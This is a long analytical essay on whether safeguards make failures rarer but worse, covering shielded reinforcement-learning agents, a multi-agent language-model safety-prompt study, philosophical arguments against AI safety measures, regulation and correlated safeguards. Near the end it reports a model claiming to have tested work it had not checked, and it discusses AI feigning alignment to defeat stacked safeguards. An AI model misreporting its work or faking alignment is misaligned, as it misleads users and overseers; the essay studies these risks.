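The table works if the agent can recognise the same state when it returns, and if somebody can identify the action that caused the disaster, which may have come much earlier, such as driving onto a slope too steep to stop on. The approach also does little about the rarest events. Shperberg and colleagues assume a long-tailed distribution, in which some dangers recur and others may never happen again, and blocking a mistake doesn't help if it would never have recurred. Some disasters are also so severe that even one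 is too many.

### Charging the agent for using its shield

An agent behind a shield can learn to stay away from danger if it loses reward whenever the shield intervenes. Markgraf and colleagues describe a common version in which the penalty is proportional to the square of the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. In the earlier example, where the shield limits the robot to 2 metres per second, a proposal of 3 incurs a penalty of 1 unit and a proposal of 10 incurs 64. The agent again has a reason to prefer 3 to 10, and to prefer 2 to both.

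This addresses the missing evidence without any collisions. It can also move the agent away from the limit if its steering or choice of actions is slightly random, because an agent operating right at the limit will keep triggering the shield by accident.

However, as Markgraf and colleagues note, the penalty changes what the agent is trying to achieve. If it is too small, the agent incurs it in order to work quickly. If it is too large, the agent may avoid narrow aisles that it could have used safely, and perform worse at deliveries. The designers have to set the penalty by trial and error, and the best value for one warehouse may not suit another.

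The penalty also depends on how much the shield changed the action, which may have little to do with the harm it prevented. Proposing 3 metres per second where the limit is 2 incurs the same penalty beside a stack of empty boxes as beside a person. A designer can set a larger penalty near people, but must again judge how severe the harm could be before anything has gone wrong. If the shield's model leaves out a danger, the shield never intervenes to prevent it, and the agent receives no penalty for approaching it.

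## Experiments with shielded and constrained agents

An agent that has always had a shield may never have learned to avoid the dangers the shield blocked. Researchers can test this by training one agent with a shield and another without, then letting both act unprotected. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a two-player version of the video game Snake.

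### A snake without its shield

Two snakes move through a network of corridors, and each has its own set of apples. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. If their heads collide, the game is a tie. The learning agent controlled one snake, and an agent trained earlier controlled the other. At each crossing, the shield calculated each corridor's risk of a collision in the next few steps and closed off the corridors where that risk was too high.

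In the main test, the rewards encouraged reckless play. An agent received 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. Könighofer and colleagues trained four agents for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and one had a strict shield that blocked any move with more than a 1 percent risk of collision. The other two had shields that also deducted 100 points for every move they blocked. One of these shields used the same 1 percent limit, and the other used a 50 percent limit. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

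| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict shield, penalty of 100 | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Permissive shield, penalty of 100 | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the strict shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. Without it, the agent that had trained behind a shield with no penalty failed to win 302 games, compared with 130 for the agent that had never had a shield. The strict version of the penalty closed only 45 percent of the gap in wins, and the permissive version only 25 percent.

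Könighofer and colleagues suggest a reason for this. An agent without a shield loses points immediately after the move that made it crash. The shield penalty instead applies to a move that might have led to a crash several steps later, so the agent may find it harder to work out what the danger was. The researchers also trained a more cautious agent, which earned 30 points for an apple and nothing for cutting off its opponent. It showed the same pattern, although the strict shield with a penalty again reduced crashes considerably.

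A thousand games are enough to measure how well a trained agent plays. But the researchers report only one result for each way of training the reckless agent, and agents trained the same way can turn out differently. The ranking of the four agents is therefore more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

The shield prevented crashes during training, which meets the first condition of the definition. An agent that has never learned to avoid collisions resembles a household that has let its precautions lapse, which is one form of the second condition. The agents differed only in how they were trained, so the shield probably caused the lapse, as the third condition requires.

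The experiment doesn't test the fourth condition. Without the shield, the dependent agent loses more games, but each defeat deducts 100 points whichever agent suffers it, so no single failure can be worse than another. Switching off a shield also exposes the agent to every danger at once, including the small ones. This is like demolishing a town's levee and counting all the floods that follow, whereas the failed-levee effect concerns the rare flood that gets past a standing levee.

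Agents trained with shields may have taken more risks. Könighofer and colleagues noticed that the three they trained this way concentrated on cutting off the other snake, which meant getting close to it, instead of eating apples at a safe distance. But the rewards encouraged every agent to cut off the other snake, and they didn't measure how close each one came.

The agent trained without penalties depends on its shield, but on average it still wins more often than an agent that never has one, as long as the shield is missing in fewer than about 17 percent of games. On these figures, a shield that fails in 5 percent of games would still be well worth having.

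### Keeping the shield on

Five years earlier, Alshiekh and colleagues had warned against removing this kind of shield. Even punishing the agent for each unsafe proposal doesn't guarantee that it will stop making them, so they concluded that "the shield has to remain active even after the learning phase". The snake experiment supports this advice, and Könighofer and colleagues give it too.

This is a good argument against training a robot with a shield and then selling it without one. It helps less when the shield is on but fails. The shield in the snake game has to finish its calculations before the snake reaches the next crossing, and nothing guarantees that it will. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second in the tests, but the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. A shield that looks only a few steps ahead is faster, but it can let the snake enter a part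 of the maze where every available move is dangerous.

A shield can also have gaps because its builders relied on approximations. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) built shields for machines whose motion is too complicated to analyse exactly. They divided the possible situations into small cells, simulated each action from a few sample points in every cell, and blocked the actions that could lead to an unsafe situation. In one test, a player had to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. With two sample points per dimension and fairly large cells, the shield let the ball stop at least once. The researchers found no failures in a million runs when they used four or more points.

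The test used a player that acted at random, because a trained one might rarely challenge the shield. Random play is a sensible way to look for common gaps, but it may hardly ever reach a small gap that a trained agent would learn to use if it brought a higher reward. A million safe runs with the random player therefore don't guarantee that the shield will be equally safe with an agent that has spent its training looking for shortcuts.

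### What a working shield achieves

The case for shields rests mainly on how agents behave while the shields are on. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), agents learned to cross two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal along slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for falling into the lava. Some agents had a shield that blocked moves with more than a 1 percent risk of ending in the lava, some had a shield with a 0.1 percent limit, and some had no shield.

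Averaged over five training runs, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. In the second world, the agent had to avoid being caught by an opponent that patrolled the grid. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

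Alshiekh and colleagues had found similar benefits in most of their tests. A simulated car with a shield took less time to learn to drive around a block and never crashed, while a car without one was still crashing when the experiment ended. In a task controlling the water level in a tank, agents with and without shields both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield didn't change the agent's score but stopped it from breaking two safety rules, one of which required it to surface before its oxygen ran out.

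These results are strong evidence for the first condition, that safeguards make failures rarer. They also show why a shield can speed up learning, since an agent that doesn't keep crashing can spend more time on the task. But the comparison somewhat favors the shield. In the grid worlds, the software generated the shield's model from the game, so the model matched the game exactly. The shielded agent therefore benefited from detailed information about the dangers, which the other agent had to discover by falling into lava. Outside a game, somebody has to write the model, and it may be wrong.

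The agents without shields might also have done better with a larger penalty. In the lava world, the penalty for falling in was only as large as the reward for reaching the goal. Pranger and Könighofer kept the shields on throughout, so their experiment can't show whether the shielded agents had come to depend on them or whether their failures would have been worse.

### A shield during training or only afterwards

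Brorholt and colleagues trained agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for a safety violation, and tested them on five tasks, including the bouncing ball, an oil pump and a car that had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. Some agents never had a shield, some trained with one, and some received one only after training. The researchers repeated each training run ten times and tested every resulting agent on 1,000 runs.

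Larger penalties made the unshielded agents safer but didn't guarantee safety. In an earlier example with the ball, penalties of 1,000 for letting it stop and 1 for each hit still produced a strategy that sometimes let it stop. When the penalty was low, the unshielded agents performed best on the task itself but broke the safety rules.

Agents trained with the shield did better than those that received it afterwards. The difference was large in the car-following task, where training with the shield reduced the average cost by 39.2 percent, from 11,371 to 6,912. Training with a shield lets an agent plan for the limits it imposes, when the agent might otherwise settle on a strategy that the shield would keep interrupting.

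In the snake game, by contrast, the agent that trained without a shield won 913 games once it had one, slightly more than the agent that had trained behind the same shield without penalties. Designers of a game could therefore let their agent crash during training and add the shield later. The car's designers have a good reason to train with the shield, even if it makes the agent more dependent, because adding it later would sacrifice a lot of performance and they could hardly let a real car crash during training.

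The car's lower cost may also reflect greater exposure to a shield failure. The task rewards following closely, so the agent that trained with the shield probably drove nearer to the car in front than the one that received its shield later. If both shields failed, the nearer car would have less room to stop. But the researchers don't report what happened to either car without its shield, or how hard it would have hit the one in front. They also compared only two ways of using a shield, and an unshielded agent with a small penalty might have driven even closer.

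When the shield was added after training, it corrected the agent an average of 13.5 times in this task. When several safe replacements were available, choosing the one that would lead to the fewest later corrections reduced the average to 11.4 but raised the cost by 3.7 percent. Choosing the lowest-cost replacement instead reduced the cost by 5.3 percent but raised the average to 17.4 corrections. If the shield has some chance of getting each correction wrong, the lower-cost option also creates more opportunities for failure.

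Penalties for blocked actions can also reduce performance. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues let some agents submit a ranked list of three actions, and the shield took the first safe one. Only the agent that submitted ranked lists without a penalty found the best route. With a penalty, the agent settled on a worse one. Together with the snake results, this suggests that penalizing an agent for relying on its shield reduces dependence only partly and may hurt performance even while the shield works.

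### How to test the full effect

To find a failed-levee effect in a learning agent, researchers would need to leave the shield on and expose the agent to a danger that the shield can't handle. The agent would also need some control over how much it puts at stake, for example by choosing its speed or the size of its load. Researchers would have to measure the damage from each failure as well as the number of failures.

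Suppose a warehouse robot without a shield learns to drive at 2 metres per second and has ten collisions in 1,000 shifts, each causing 1 unit of damage. A second robot trains behind a shield and learns to drive at 4 metres per second. It has one collision in 1,000 shifts, when the shield fails to detect a wet floor. At twice the speed, the collision has four times the energy, so suppose it causes 4 units of damage. Total damage is 4 units instead of 10, but the shielded robot's collision is four times as bad as each of the unshielded robot's.

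This would meet all four conditions if the same wet floor would have caused less damage to a robot that had never had a shield. The warehouse would still be better off overall with the shield. If the shield missed three collisions instead of one, total damage would be 12 units, and the shield would have increased average damage too. Researchers could not tell these cases apart just by switching off the shield and counting collisions.

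The researchers should also compare the shielded robot with an unshielded one trained to be as careful as its designers could reasonably make it, because any shield looks good next to a robot that isn't penalized for collisions. They should repeat the training several times, since one unusually reckless robot could otherwise skew the result.

Limits on tail risk need the same kind of measurement. The hedging experiment by Pérez Mendoza and Godin shows that researchers can compare the severity of rare failures, at least in a simulated market where all losses are financial. A robot's designers would first have to decide how to weigh different kinds of harm, such as damaged shelves and injured people, against each other.

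### Groups of language models

A language model can read that it is protected, so in principle it could take more risks for the same reason some people do. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) makes a related claim about groups of language models, comparing their behaviour to Wilde's risk homeostasis. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, argues that safety instructions can cause harm, as medical treatment can (iatrogenesis), and calls this "alignment backfire".

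Each simulation placed ten agents with different personalities in a residential facility run by an authority figure. Over 15 turns, scripted events escalated from minor friction to sexual coercion, punishment of anyone who resisted, and enforced silence. Some agents received a safety prompt, short English instructions to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive situations and to protect vulnerable people. The other agents couldn't see who had received it.

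In the first of the four studies, Fukui ran 150 simulations, half in Japanese and half in English, giving the prompt to anywhere from none to all ten of the agents. He scored each group on a "collective pathology" index. As more agents received the prompt, the average score fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English, indicating less pathology, but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese.

The second study extended this to 16 languages and 1,174 simulations with one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Increasing the number of prompted agents from zero to ten lowered the index in eight languages, most of all in English, Russian and Turkish, and raised it in the other eight, most of all in Dutch, Italian and French. Those last three are spoken in fairly individualistic countries, so the results don't fit the simple idea that the prompt backfires in cultures that value group harmony.

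Fukui sorted the languages into two groups by whether the index had risen or fallen in the first stage of the study, so the groups were bound to differ on that measure. When he analysed the results across different numbers of prompted agents, the decrease was clear in the group where the index had fallen, but the increase in the other group was small and not statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence that the prompt works in some languages and does little in others, but much weaker evidence that it does harm in eight of them.

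Much also depends on what the index counts. The program searched the agents' messages for three things and put each on a common scale, with the average at zero:

pathology = private thoughts + sexual content − protective language.

The pathology score counts private thoughts, which are identified by punctuation such as brackets or asterisks around a remark. An agent that writes "(I don't like this)" before refusing an order therefore raises its group's score. In the second study, private thoughts were the only one of the score's three components that differed significantly between the two groups of languages. The prompt didn't lead to significantly more sexual content in the languages where it supposedly backfired than in the others.

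By contrast, when the authority figure ordered everyone to be silent, the Japanese agents' refusal rate was higher in groups where all ten had the prompt (74 percent) than in groups where none did (52 percent). Fukui argues that these refusals were less useful than they seem, because the agents tended to appeal to everyone to protect each other instead of defending a particular person. That is a fair concern about the quality of the protection, but the prompt didn't cause this tendency, since about 89 percent of protective remarks in Japanese took this form whether or not the agents had the prompt.

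Fukui also reports that the prompt increased "dissociation" in 15 of the 16 languages. He describes this as a gap between what the agents said and what they did, and measures it like this:

dissociation = private thoughts + protective language − sexual content.

An agent that follows the prompt perfectly will use more protective language and less sexual content, and both changes raise its dissociation score. If protective language rises by one unit, sexual content falls by one unit, and private thoughts stay the same, the pathology score falls by 2 and the dissociation score rises by 2. The English results look rather like this, with a large fall in pathology and a rise in dissociation. The finding therefore can't show that the prompt left a hidden problem behind.

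In a third study, of 180 simulations, Fukui tested a remedy by telling agents to address people by name and focus on what each person needed. In Japanese, the agents referred to individuals far more often, but the pathology index rose slightly instead of falling, and the evidence for that rise was weak. The instruction appeared to help agents resist the order to be silent, raising the refusal rate from 37.6 percent with the standard prompt to 62.5 percent. However, agents with the standard prompt had refused that order about three-quarters of the time in the first study, in both languages. Because the same prompt produced such different rates in two studies, the apparent gain of 25 percentage points needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

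The final study ran 80 simulations with three families of models. The prompt worked in English in all three, but whether it backfired in Japanese depended on the model. In the abstract, Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered, meaning that he recorded his predictions in advance. But in the methods section, he describes the first study, where he found the backfire, as exploratory.

None of this tests risk homeostasis, which concerns how people respond to being safer. The prompt told the agents to refuse harmful requests and protect others, without telling them that they were safer. That is closer to telling a driver to slow down than to fitting better brakes. Fukui suggests that the Japanese agents treated their own talk of harmony as proof that the group was safe, but he didn't measure what they believed about the danger or how much risk they were willing to take.

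The study mainly provides evidence about the first of the four conditions, since the prompt reduced the measured problems in English and several other languages. Fukui can attribute differences in the scores to the prompt because he controlled which agents received it, but the scores don't measure exposure. The simulations had no safeguard that blocked small harms and then failed against a larger one, so they provide no evidence about whether such a failure would be worse.

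In a more direct test, researchers would tell some agents that a filter will stop any harmful action, tell others that there is no filter, and offer both groups the same choice between cautious and risky plans. They could separately vary whether the filter works, to distinguish the effect of believing in protection from the effect of having it. If the agents that believed in the filter chose riskier plans, that would be risk compensation. It would be risk homeostasis only if the added risk cancelled the filter's whole benefit, and continued to do so when the researchers made the filter stronger or weaker. To look for a failed-levee effect, the researchers would let one harmful action through and compare the damage with what agents without a filter would have caused in the same situation.

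## AI developers and users who rely on safeguards

A developer who trusts a safeguard might release a more powerful AI system, and a user who trusts it might stop checking the system's work. According to one philosophical argument, safety measures could make AI more dangerous even if nobody becomes careless.

### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling in the end. Without chalk she falls soon and breaks a few bones, and with it she falls from higher up and may die. An onlooker who knows all this shouldn't give her the chalk. The argument about AI has the same form, with four premises:

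1. AI will suffer a failure.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. If people expect an action to make things worse, they shouldn't take it.

Together, these premises imply that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion unbelievable to say which premise is false. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt most ordinary precautions from the argument because, for example, sterilising a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous later.

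The argument resembles the failed-levee effect but assumes less. A levee has to cause some of the growth behind it, but AI might gain power at the same rate with or without safety measures, in which case the measures only have to postpone the first failure. If a town grows equally fast with or without a levee, and the levee holds for thirty years, the first flood to get in will hit a bigger town than the first flood would have hit without the levee. But the levee hasn't made any flood worse, because the later flood would have hit the same town anyway. The third premise compares two different events, while the definition of a failed-levee effect compares the same event with and without the safeguard.

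Safety measures might also make AI become more powerful faster, much as the agent in the earlier model of choice responded to extra safety by increasing its activity. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, predicts that researchers will keep making AI more powerful for as long as it seems safe. If so, safety measures would cause some of the growth in AI's power, and the comparison with levees would be much closer.

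### Is failure certain?

If failure is avoidable, safety measures might prevent it altogether. Suppose a failure is certain without them and does 2 units of harm, while a failure with them would do 10. The measures then reduce expected harm if they bring the chance of ever having a failure below 20 percent. In general, the chance of failure has to fall by a larger factor than the harm from a failure rises.

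Cappelen and colleagues use "optimism" to mean the hope of achieving this. They point out that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, because when safety work makes disasters less frequent, the longer wait makes the next one worse.

If the risk of failure stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent over a century and approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the risk starts at 10 percent a year and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19 percent. Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on how quickly the risk falls.

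Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to think the risk won't fall quickly enough. Safety measures depend on fallible "bottlenecks", such as programmers, regulators and off switches, which limit their reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Finally, even if AI helps improve safety, protection and danger will fluctuate, and one bad period may be enough to cause a disaster.

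The first reason is the most persuasive, because if the yearly risk never falls below some level above zero, failure is certain in the long run. But the long run could be centuries, and a delay that long would greatly benefit the people who live in the meantime. The other two reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how fast AI safety improves relative to AI's capacity for harm.

### What happens after the first failure

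The argument also depends on what people do after AI fails. Suppose AI gains one unit of power a year, and a failure does harm equal to AI's power at the time. The chance of a failure is 50 percent a year without safety measures and 10 percent with them. On average, the first failure comes in year 2 without the measures and in year 10 with them, so the first failure does five times as much harm with the measures in place.

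The table shows the expected total harm over 20 years. This harm depends on how likely each failure is to end AI development, for example by leading to a ban.

| Chance that a failure ends development | Total harm without safety measures | Total harm with them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| 20% | 31.8 | 16.3 |
| 0% | 105 | 21 |

If the first failure always ends development, the argument against safety measures is correct, and it is better for that failure to come early. If early failures teach people nothing, safety measures cut the total harm by four-fifths. Using safety measures and going without them do equally well when each failure has roughly a 37 percent chance of ending development. The argument against safety measures therefore depends on people learning a lot from early failures.

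Cappelen and colleagues use the name holism for replies that look beyond the first failure. One such reply is that a bigger first failure is better because it teaches people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb go worse, they make every climb go worse. In the example above, safety measures do make each failure more harmful, but they also delay the first two from years 2 and 4 to around years 10 and 20. As a result, there are only about two failures in 20 years instead of ten.

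Their answer is stronger if each failure sends AI back to the start. The long-run harm in the example then averages 1 unit a year with or without safety measures. But if harm rises with the square of AI's power, it averages 19 units a year with them and 3 without. Nobody knows whether a disaster would set AI back that far, though it seems unlikely if the knowledge and the computers survive.

A second version of holism counts the good that AI does before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the long-term benefits are too speculative to rely on, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. The warning is reasonable, but it also weakens their second premise, which requires people to predict what will happen to the world after failures of different sizes.

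The third version assumes that the worst disaster will happen whatever anyone does. If a terrorist is going to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved, then people should save it, even though this makes the first attack larger. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that AI is similar, because later disasters may not be inevitable and the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety measures could also attract investment and make the final disaster happen sooner. The disagreement is again about how much people learn from an early disaster.

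### Which failures teach people something

*AI Survival Stories* treats accidents as one way humanity might come to ban dangerous AI research. In an imagined case, a safety technology prevents an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts further development, and in 2040 the technology can't stop a more powerful AI from destroying humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing a particular accident may barely affect the chance of a ban and spares the victims. They recommend preparing to use any accidents that do occur to win support for restrictions.

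They expect larger accidents to be more likely to lead to a ban, but their own examples show that size isn't the only factor. By their account, nobody was injured in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, yet it significantly affected reactor construction. Cars kill over a million people a year, but governments haven't banned them. An accident will also have less effect if people can blame human error or think that a small repair would prevent another.

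They add that a near-accident might be enough to teach people the lesson. If so, safety measures needn't deprive people of it, because a developer who stops an attack can publish what the attack would have done. This might not always work, since people in the experiments on near misses sometimes became less cautious after a lucky escape.

### Softening the fall and stopping the climb

The climber's friends could also put a mattress under her, which Cappelen and colleagues call mitigation. This challenges the second premise, because a fall from higher up need not hurt more. They reply that rescue measures depend on the same fallible people as prevention, and that harm is harder to undo than to avoid. Some harm, such as loss of life, is permanent.

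They also argue that mitigation can make things worse by changing when failures happen, even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the harm from a failure is the square of the number of years before it happens. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9, the average date is still year 5, but the average harm rises to 41 units.

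However, they concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely, and the climber can grab one on the way down. She may climb higher because of them and still be safer overall. This concession limits the argument to safety measures that delay a failure without doing enough to reduce its harm. The section on field studies used the same distinction to separate the levee from cushioning equipment.

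One forum commenter objected that the paper by Cappelen and colleagues overlooks the main safety measure under discussion, a pause in AI development. Unlike chalk, which lets a climber get higher before falling, a pause delays failure without letting AI become more powerful, so the third premise doesn't apply while the pause lasts. If development then resumes as before, the pause has only postponed the same danger, unless people have used the time to make development safer.

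### Weak rules that reduce safety

A rule meant to make AI safer can also lead a developer to put less effort into safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and decides how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can add more safety. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

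In a simple case, the revenue equals the final level of safety *s* and the companies split it equally. If the generalist contributes *g*, the payoffs are:

generalist: *s*/2 − *g*²

specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Each company pays the square of its own contribution, so every further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, both contribute 0.25, and the final safety level is 0.5.

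Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4. The generalist can choose to contribute nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway and can still make a small profit. The generalist receives half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The product ends up less safe than without the rule.

| Floor for the generalist | Floor for the specialist | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
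|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this case, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety, by up to a quarter. A lower floor has no effect, because the generalist earns more by contributing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form in which both companies receive part of the revenue has some weak floor that will backfire.

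A floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, since the specialist has to meet it, but it can still eliminate the specialist's entire profit, as in the third row. Suitable floors for both companies prevent the generalist from leaving the work to the specialist. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation. The companies could have agreed to these contributions themselves, but the specialist would then have gained by doing less than it promised. Regulation prevents this by making the contributions mandatory.

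The generalist behaves like the simulated households that gave up flood-proofing once they had a dike. In both models, protection from one source leads somebody else to provide less, and in the model of regulation this can reduce total protection. But that model treats safety as a single number, so it can't be used to tell whether the remaining failures are rarer and larger. It also assumes that buyers pay for safety and that both companies obey the rules. If the generalist wouldn't have invested in safety without a rule, it has no investment to withdraw. The model gives regulators reason to be wary of setting a standard just below what companies already achieve and applying it only to those that adapt AI models.

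### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards in the hope that one will work if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single safeguard.

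Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for alignment, which means making AI behave as its developers intend, and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are fairly cheap and fit into current training methods. In one, people rate an AI's answers; in another, a second AI rates them according to written principles; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI.

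All three could fail if AI improves suddenly or becomes far more capable than people, if it learns early to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing one. They could also fail if training on one narrow task makes an AI misbehave more widely, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. A developer who uses all three therefore has less protection than three independent safeguards would provide.

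Other combinations of safeguards look better. According to Dung and Mai, AI debate and representation engineering have mostly different weaknesses, although both could fail if an AI generalises badly from its training. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, which could help expose one that is pretending. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns inside an AI that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

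Safeguards that share a weakness can stop nearly all ordinary mistakes and still fail against a rarer danger. Suppose an AI attempts 10,000 harmful actions, and three safeguards check each one. In 9,900 cases, each safeguard misses 10 percent independently of the others, so only about 10 harmful actions get through. The other 100 occur in a situation that defeats all three safeguards, so they all get through. The safeguards have stopped almost 99 percent of the harmful actions, but over 90 percent of those that remain come from the shared weakness. If those are also the most serious ones, the safeguards have prevented only less serious failures.

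Dung and Mai didn't measure how serious the shared failures would be. A capable AI that pretends to be aligned could plausibly do more harm than one that makes ordinary mistakes, but that is a judgement about AI systems that may not exist yet. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, also counts types of weakness without estimating how often each would occur. Two techniques could share a weakness and still fail on different occasions.

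Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object more broadly to judging safety one component at a time. They reject the focus on existential risk that Cappelen and colleagues start from. Drawing on studies of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they argue that organisations often multiply the small failure probabilities of separate parts and then ignore the tiny result, which gives them a false sense of control. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. A filter on an AI's answers is one such part, so testing it can't establish that the whole system is safe.

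### Releasing powerful models behind safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, with relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the public version has new classifiers, which are programs that detect requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When they detect a cybersecurity request, an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic writes that the new safeguards "enable us to safely release it for general use".

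Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as writing programs that exploit security flaws. Anthropic also believed that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. The company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but thought this was much less clear than for earlier models. If the safeguards failed, the public could gain abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for its partners. Anthropic's tests suggested that the cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

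The release fits part of the definition of a failed-levee effect. The safeguards make ordinary misuse harder, and by its own account Anthropic relied on them when it gave far more people access to a powerful model. But that account doesn't establish what the company would have done without them. It might have kept the whole model for its partners, trained a weaker one for the public or relied on different protections. The release also doesn't show that a failure of the safeguards would cause more harm than would have occurred under those alternatives, particularly if a competitor would have released a similar model anyway.

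One of the new safeguards also works against the third premise of the climbing argument. It applies to requests for help with developing the most advanced AI models, because Anthropic worries about speeding up developers whose safeguards may be weaker. If it succeeds, it slows the growth in power that would make a later failure worse.

The system card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the strongest overall cybersecurity abilities of any model Anthropic had released. The public version keeps many of the earlier restrictions but allows some searching for security flaws. This could help defenders as well as attackers, so allowing it isn't necessarily complacent. OpenAI's "Path to Astra" likewise treats safeguards as grounds for releasing a very capable model, GPT-6 Astra. Because two companies reason this way, it is plausible that the practice is common, but this doesn't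 show that safeguards cause companies to take more risk overall.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some tests it had assumed to be isolated had reached real organisations. Isolation is also a safeguard, and a tester who trusts it may give an AI tasks that would be reckless on an open network. If the isolation fails, those tasks could endanger organisations that never agreed to take part and may not know about the test.

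These incidents could meet the last condition of the definition. Without any isolation, responsible testers presumably wouldn't have run the same tests, and the organisations would have been safer. But the testers might have run them with other precautions, or the same faults might have gone unnoticed until a real attacker used the model. The incidents show that developers relied on a safeguard that failed, but not that a more reliable one would have led to even riskier tests, or that testing did more harm than good.

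Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training that summer, which is evidence that developers do learn from small failures. None of the incidents came near the 10,000 deaths that Cappelen and colleagues require for a failure, so people can learn from events that their argument leaves out.

A pause is weaker evidence of lasting correction. On the stretch of the Mississippi that flooded in 1993, population growth slowed for a while and later sped up again. A company that uses a pause to improve its safeguards, then releases a more powerful model because of them, resembles a town that raises its levee and keeps building. Better evidence would be a lasting change in what the company allows an AI to do, or in how much harm the AI could do if the new safeguards failed. Pauses can also have other causes. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models stopped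 on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. Bike4Mind is a software vendor and not an ideal source, but if its account is right, the interruption isn't evidence that Anthropic was correcting itself.

### Users who check less

Users who rely on a safeguard may stop checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, makes 20 ordinary mistakes in 1,000 tasks and one unusual mistake that no filter can detect. A user who checks everything catches 80 percent of each kind, so an average of 4 ordinary mistakes and 0.2 unusual ones get through. The developer then adds a filter that stops 90 percent of the ordinary mistakes, and the user stops checking.

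Now 2 ordinary mistakes and 1 unusual one get through. The total has fallen from 4.2 to 3, but unusual mistakes get through five times as often. If an unusual mistake does more than 2.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the user is worse off on average. If the user has the filter and keeps checking, only 0.4 ordinary mistakes and 0.2 unusual ones get through.

The new safeguards on Fable 5 detect dangerous subjects, not careless work. Anthropic describes cases in which Mythos 5 reported that a software release was healthy without checking it properly, or claimed to have tested its work from start to finish when it hadn't. A user who hears that a model has strong safeguards may wrongly assume that they catch such mistakes.

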